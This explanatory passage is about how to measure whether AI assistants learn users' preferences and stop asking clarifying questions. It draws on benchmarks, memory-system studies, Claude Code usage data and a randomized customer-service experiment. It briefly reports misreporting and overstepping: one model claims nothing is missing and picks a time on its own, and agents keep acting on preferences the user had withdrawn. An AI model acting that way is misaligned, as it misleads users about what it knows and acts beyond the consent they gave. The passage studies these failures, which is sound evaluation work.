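Three of the four models most often chose to fill in missing details without asking, although they had no information about the user. A user who likes that will think the assistant has understood them. On preferences about missing details and handling several topics, the models without memory chose correctly 50% to 75% of the time for one of the four users, whose preferences were closer to the models' defaults, and never for another.

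An assistant that asks few questions and makes few mistakes may have learned nothing, and its user may discover this only when their preferences differ from the model's defaults. To test for learning, a developer should therefore concentrate on users who want something other than the default. If the model books aisle seats by default, correctly booking a window seat is much better evidence of learning than correctly booking an aisle seat.

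An assistant can keep its default behavior even when it can identify the right setting. When told the correct setting, the models almost always chose it but did not always act on it. A judge model rated how well their behavior followed the setting, from 1 to 5. Among correct choices, 61% led to a rating of at least 4 when the user wanted questions about missing details one at a time, compared with 74% when the user wanted them all together. In most of the failures, the assistant asked too little and made assumptions.

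For example, one user wanted a calendar entry for dropping off prints at a framing shop but hadn't decided when to arrive. HY4-Preview correctly chose to ask for missing details one at a time, but then stated that nothing was missing and picked a time itself. More memory would not fix this error, because the model already had the user's preference right and apparently failed to detect that a question was needed.

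### What the simulated users leave out

MemPABench's simulated users give much clearer feedback than most real people would. Whenever the assistant shows the behavior under test, the user approves or objects in the next message. Two annotators checked a sample of 112 sessions and confirmed that these reactions revealed the user's preference in 99.3% of them. An assistant that learns poorly from such reliable feedback would probably do worse with users who often say nothing.

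On the other hand, each stable preference came up in only three sessions. The Bayesian assistant from an earlier section would be 80% sure after three consistent answers. Real users may repeat a preference dozens of times, which would make it easier to learn. The benchmark also measures whether the assistant chooses the right way of working, so its percentages don't show how often the assistant asks questions.

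### Marking a preference as withdrawn

Many memory systems overwrite or delete an old preference when the user changes it. *HabitusMem*, from November 2026, instead has a language model write a record with four parts: a claim about the user, the evidence for it, the situations in which it applies, and its status. In the seat example, a record might look like this:

prefers the aisle | evidence: eight bookings | scope: solo business trips | status: active

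A preference's status changes to "superseded" if the user now prefers something else, and to "retracted" if the user has asked the assistant to stop using the preference. The assistant can act on the new preference when the old one is superseded, but a retraction may leave no replacement, in which case the assistant has to ask again if the task depends on that preference.

Keeping a retracted record also helps the assistant avoid the old preference. In one test, a user had asked the assistant to forget a liking for modernist architecture and later wanted renovation ideas. Three of the four possible answers restated the preference in different words, and the assistant used the retracted record to recognize and reject them.

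But such records don't guarantee the right behavior. The researchers wrote short histories on ten topics and changed one element at a time, keeping the question and the four possible answers the same. The table shows how many of the ten questions two agents answered correctly, and how one of them did with plain notes that had no fields for evidence, scope or status.

| What the history established | Qwen agent, full records | DeepSeek agent, full records | Qwen agent, plain notes |
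|---|---|---|---|
| The preference still holds | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A new preference has replaced it | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| The user has withdrawn it | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| It holds only with a partner, and the user is alone | 10 | 2 | 7 |

The memory recorded the withdrawal in all ten cases, but the agents obeyed it in only one or two, so the failure came after the withdrawal was recorded. Ten cases are too few to estimate rates precisely. The test also can't show whether an assistant would resume its questions, because asking the user was not one of the available answers.

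If the user withdraws a permission, a note in the assistant's memory is not enough. The developer should have the software block the action until the user approves it again.

### Preferences in the model's weights

Developers can also train a model on a user's data, which stores the user's preferences in its weights. Emptying a memory file doesn't remove those preferences, so the assistant may still proceed without asking. The removal test would then wrongly suggest that learning played no part.

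The developer can still run the test if the user's preferences are in a separate set of added weights. *PRIME* (2025) keeps a text profile and a small set of such weights for each user. When it replaced both with another user's, performance fell on every measure. If training has changed the main model, the developer needs a copy from before that training, with everything else kept the same.

A model may also use a person's history to recognize them. In a further experiment, Romanova and colleagues replaced each user's history with a similar user's, keeping the same substitute throughout training. The model reached 78.9% accuracy, almost as high as when trained with the users' own histories. When they then gave this model the users' own histories, its accuracy fell to 76.1%. The model may have learned to treat the substituted history as an identifier for the user, or it may have adapted to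 the topics in it, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

To reduce this problem, a developer can test the assistant on users whose data was not in its training. Substituting a similar user's history lowered accuracy by 3.2 points for users the model had seen in training, but by only 0.65 points for new users, a difference that could be due to chance. An assistant that seems to use its memory well for users it was trained on may therefore use it less well for new ones.

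### When questions return for the wrong reason

If questions return after the developer removes the memory, the assistant may only be confused. For example, it might still have instructions to consult notes that no longer exist, and so might ask about details the user has already given.

Zhang and colleagues found that a change in behavior can be weak evidence that memory guides a decision. They put a robot in the same situation with two different histories that called for different actions. When the robot had to return a block to its tray, its movements differed in all 64 pairs of histories, but it consistently chose the right tray in only 20. In another task, its movements differed in all 24 pairs, but it always headed for the same tray regardless of its history.

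An asking rate can mislead in the same way. An assistant that asked at random in 31% of tasks after losing its memory would show the same rise as A, but it would miss 69% of the needed questions and have a sensitivity (d′) of zero.

The developer should therefore check what the new questions are about. If the assistant used to rely on a remembered seat preference, it should now ask about the seat and use the answer to make the booking. It should not ask more often when the request already names a seat. The developer can then restore the memory and repeat the tasks. If the memory was why the assistant didn't ask, the questions about seats should disappear again, while questions about matters the user has never settled should remain.

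## What usage records from deployed assistants can show

Usage records show what happened with real users, often over hundreds of thousands of sessions, whereas experiments on copies of an assistant show what it does under conditions a developer chooses. But users, tasks, models and products all change while the records accumulate, and any of these changes can affect how often the assistant asks questions.

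### The Claude Code study

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes millions of interactions with the company's models, including sessions with its programming assistant, Claude Code. For privacy reasons the researchers could not inspect the sessions by hand, so Claude classified them. In the table, a turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the next time Claude stops.

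| What the study counted | Who acts | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying questions | Claude | More than twice as frequent on the most complex tasks as on the simplest |
| Interruptions | User | About 5% of turns for users with around 10 sessions, about 9% for experienced users |
| Automatic approval of all actions | User | About 20% of sessions for users with fewer than 50 sessions, over 40% by 750 sessions |
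| Interventions by Anthropic's own staff | User | 5.4 per session in August 2025, 3.3 in December |

Only the first finding is about the assistant's questions, and it compares tasks rather than time periods, so the main results don't show whether Claude asks a user fewer questions the longer they work together.

Anthropic sees the extra questions on complex tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. An assistant that asked questions at random moments, but twice as often on complex tasks, would produce the same figures. Claude Code's Plan Mode, in which the assistant prepares a plan before it changes anything, could also contribute, since people may use it mostly for complex work. The model that rates complexity may also rate a session as more complex because it contains many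 questions.

The reasons for stopping are more informative than the total number of stops. Claude classified 35% of its stops as offering a choice between approaches, 21% as gathering test results or other diagnostic information, 13% as clarifying a vague request, 12% as requesting credentials or access, and 11% as seeking approval. Learning a user's preferences should reduce questions that offer a choice of approach or clarify a vague request, but not requests for approval.

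Even a detailed log doesn't show that a question was needed. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), a case study of programming with AI agents, counted 35 structured questions from Claude Code, and 24 of them included an option to accept the current state or stop. Some of those questions may have been about ending the work early rather than about a missing fact.

### Experienced users are different people

The findings about experience compare people with few sessions to people with many, so the rate of automatic approval can rise with experience even if nobody changes their behavior. Suppose 1,000 people start using an assistant, and 200 of them approve everything automatically from the first day while the other 800 never do. The rate is 20%. If all 200 are still using the assistant at session 750 but only 300 of the others are, the rate is 40%.

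The users with the most sessions on Anthropic's curve are unusual. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the study appeared five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. The researchers would have to follow the same people throughout to tell whether users changed their habits or the mix of users changed.

Tasks and default settings could also explain part of the pattern. Anthropic notes that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder work. New users have to approve each action unless they change the settings, which gives them less reason to interrupt.

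A change in who uses the assistant can also affect how often it asks questions. In *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026), a test of how models clarify software requirements, the models tended to ask questions for more rounds when the simulated user was vague. If vague users leave, the asking rate may fall even though the assistant has learned nothing.

### Fewer interventions are not fewer questions

The drop from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions per session shows how often people stepped in, not how often Claude asked questions. Asking more useful questions early on could itself reduce interventions by leaving staff less to correct. Interventions could also fall because people stopped checking.

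Over the same months, Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, which makes careless supervision a less likely explanation. But Claude judged both how difficult the tasks were and whether they succeeded. The success rate also covers only the hardest tasks, while the intervention figure is apparently an average over all sessions, so an easier mix of sessions could have reduced interventions without affecting the success rate.

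Approval settings cause a similar confusion. Suppose an assistant asks one question per session, and the product also requests approval for ten actions unless the user has turned on automatic approval. If automatic approval rises from 20% to 40% of sessions, the average number of stops per session falls from 9 to 7, even though the assistant asks as many questions as before. A developer should therefore count the assistant's questions separately from the product's approval requests.

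### Independent records of the same product

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who publish their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, much less often than in Anthropic's data. Users interrupted it more often than that, in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, whereas in Anthropic's data Claude's questions outnumbered interruptions. The results may differ partly because the users differ and partly because the definitions do. *SWE-chat*'s example of a clarification request is a call to Claude Code's question tool, and a count of such calls would leave out questions written as ordinary text.

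Users also pushed back after about 46% of prompts by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something had failed. The figure is approximate because the model that labeled the prompts agreed with human judgments of pushback in 79 of 100 cases. It still shows that users can correct an assistant often while it asks them almost nothing.

The rates of questions, interruptions and pushback stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026. But a stable average can hide changes that cancel out, and the sample grew from 205 software projects in April to 707 in September.

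How often agents ask questions also depends on the kind of work. Agents asked in 6.8% of turns when the user wanted code written and 2.7% when the user wanted code explained or tested. A shift away from writing code would therefore lower the overall rate, and the mix of work can change a lot. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in seven months.

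### A randomized experiment in customer service

An experiment can rule out many of these explanations. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that Alibaba ran on its shopping platform Taobao in August 2024. The company randomly assigned 647 customer-service workers to two groups. In one group, an AI agent handled the standardized chats under the worker's supervision, and the worker handled the rest. In the other group, workers handled every chat themselves.

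For the standardized chats, the AI lowered the average customer rating by 0.41 points on a five-point scale and shortened the chats by about 15%. It did not clearly change the share of customers who contacted the company again about the same problem within seven days. Because workers were assigned at random, these results are good evidence of the AI's effects.

The researchers then divided the AI's chats by how a human became involved. Monitoring software escalated a chat if the request went beyond what the AI could do (a technical escalation) or if the customer seemed frustrated or doubtful (an emotional one). Workers could also step in on their own initiative. The table compares each group with similar chats that humans handled from the start.

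| What happened | Share of AI chats | Difference in rating | Difference in repeat contacts | Difference in duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 44.1% | −0.01 | +0.4 points | +21% |
| Emotional escalation | 8.6% | −0.93 | +6.0 points | +50% |
| Worker stepped in | 12.3% | −0.52 | −3.2 points | +10% |
| No escalation | 35.0% | −0.86 | −0.6 points | −48% |

Customers rated the chats without an escalation almost as poorly as the emotional escalations, even though these chats would look successful in a log because they were fast and needed no human. These customers did not return more often, so Wang and colleagues suspect that they disliked how the AI communicated, not that it failed to solve their problems. However, a customer who gives up doesn't return either. Only about 16% of the chats in this comparison had a rating, but the result is still a reason not to treat the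 absence of an escalation as approval.

### Why the escalation types are harder to compare

Alibaba randomly chose which workers got the AI, but not which chats would escalate. Escalation depended on the customer, the problem and how the conversation went. An emotional escalation may get a low rating because the handover came too late, or because the customer would have been dissatisfied anyway.

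To reduce this problem, the researchers matched each AI chat with a human-handled one on details such as the type of issue, the worker's past performance, and the mood and urgency of the customer's first message. But matching cannot account for differences that the records don't contain. Suppose half of all customers are patient and rate their chats 4, while the other half are impatient and rate them 3, and their first messages look the same. Suppose the AI has no effect on ratings, but impatient customers trigger emotional escalations. AI chats with an emotional escalation will then average 3 and those without one will average 4, while the matched human-handled chats average 3.5. The AI will seem to lower ratings by 0.5 in chats with an escalation and raise them by 0.5 in the rest.

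Such sorting would make the chats without an escalation look better than they were, so it doesn't explain their low ratings, though some other unrecorded difference might. The four differences in rating, weighted by the groups' shares, average −0.45, close to the −0.41 from the randomized experiment. About two thirds of that average comes from chats without an escalation. The experiment therefore supports the overall drop, but the estimate of how much each group contributes depends on the matching.

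The same problem affects comparisons between tasks with and without a question from the assistant. In *PersonaCUABench*, among tasks that required an action, agents asked questions 31% of the time on tasks that also failed in their original wording and 26% of the time on the others. Questions could therefore seem to cause failure because they are more common on hard tasks. Among attempts at the same task, those with a question did better for four models and worse for five.

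A company could learn more by taking a random sample of the low-risk chats that the AI would otherwise finish alone and handing them to a person. Comparing the results with those of the chats the AI did finish alone would show what human involvement adds. Similarly, having an assistant ask questions at random shows what it misses when it doesn't ask.

### What the records should contain

A log of questions and completed tasks is not enough to explain a falling asking rate. For each task, the developer also needs the following:

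| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| An anonymous user identifier and the number of earlier sessions | Follows the same people over time and shows who has left |
| Task type and difficulty, judged from the request alone | Detects an easier mix of tasks without letting the assistant's questions influence the rating |
| The version of the memory, and which entries the assistant saw | Shows whether it had relevant knowledge of the user |
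| Model version, product version, instructions and settings | Dates every change that could affect behavior |
| Each question, its reason and its answer | Separates facts, permissions and handovers |
| Later corrections, reversals and abandoned tasks | Reveals some errors that were invisible when the task ended |

Knowing the model version is not enough, because a company can change an assistant's behavior without changing its model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes from spring 2026. The company lowered the default amount of reasoning, a bug repeatedly deleted the record of earlier reasoning, and a new instruction limited the length of replies. Each change affected different users at different times, and together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. None affected customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's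 programming interface (API).

A product change can also alter what a logged question means. Anthropic says in its release notes for Claude Code that question dialogs no longer continue automatically by default. Before that change, a question could appear in the log even though the assistant had continued without an answer.

A change in what the logs record can look like a change in the assistant's behavior. Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the assistant had begun to edit more readily and research less (InfoQ, 2026). A member of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that a display setting had removed the model's reasoning from locally stored transcripts and that this had probably influenced the analysis. Anthropic later confirmed some real problems, so the audit seems to have picked up changes in both the logs and the assistant's behavior.

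Later corrections are valuable but incomplete evidence. Baumann and colleagues linked sessions to the code that programmers eventually saved, and found that 59% of the agents' code survived. Their data leave out sessions in which the user discarded everything. If such sessions made up 20% of the total and each scored zero, the average success rating would fall from 73 to 59 out of 100. Surviving code may also be incorrect, because the user may not have checked it.

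### Comparing the same users across a model update

An assistant may ask fewer questions after a change of model without performing worse. On the simulated office tasks in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked less than half as often as GPT-5.2 but succeeded in more sessions (11% against 3%).

A developer can separate the effect of learning a user's preferences from the effect of a model update, because the update happens on a known date and the user's stored preferences should be almost the same the day before and the day after. In this invented example, the established users are the same people throughout, the new users are in their first week, and all the tasks are calendar requests of similar difficulty.

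| | First week of use, old model | Week before the update | Week after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established users | 30% | 18% | 12% |
| New users | – | 30% | 20% |

The established users' question rate fell from 30% to 18% while the model stayed the same, as it would if the assistant were learning their preferences. The rate for new users was still 30% just before the update, so the product had not started asking everyone less. The update then reduced both groups' rates by a third. The assistant had no stored preferences for the new users that could explain their drop, so the new model is the likely cause. If the rate had fallen only for established users, the new model might instead have been making better use of its memory.

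If the tasks were independent, detecting the drop among new users would take about 290 tasks in each week, and detecting the smaller drop among established users would take about 550.

The comparison can still mislead if users try harder tasks on a new model, or if its release attracts a different kind of new user. Giving the new model to a random half of users for two weeks would avoid both problems. Anthropic has said it will introduce some product changes gradually, and a gradual release can serve as an experiment if the company picks at random who gets the change first.

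Dates alone may not be enough to separate the effects of overlapping changes. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning on March 4 and restored it on April 7, but a bug that deleted earlier reasoning lasted from March 26 to April 10. A developer could isolate the effect of the lower default by comparing the weeks before March 4 with the period from March 4 to March 25. The instruction limiting reply length arrived on April 16, together with a new model, Opus 4.7. People who stayed on Opus 4.6 got the instruction without the new model, so their records could help separate the two effects. Anthropic does not report how any of these changes affected the asking rate.

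A gradual trend is weaker evidence than a sudden drop. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns in Claude Code (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic argues that better models alone would have produced jumps at each release, whereas the growth was smooth. But if users switch to a new model at different times, the overall trend can be smooth even when each user's experience changes abruptly. Aligning the records by each user's switch date would reveal such jumps.

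Once the developer knows that an update lowered the asking rate, they can use paired tasks and a review of randomly chosen everyday tasks to find out whether the questions the assistant stopped asking were needed.
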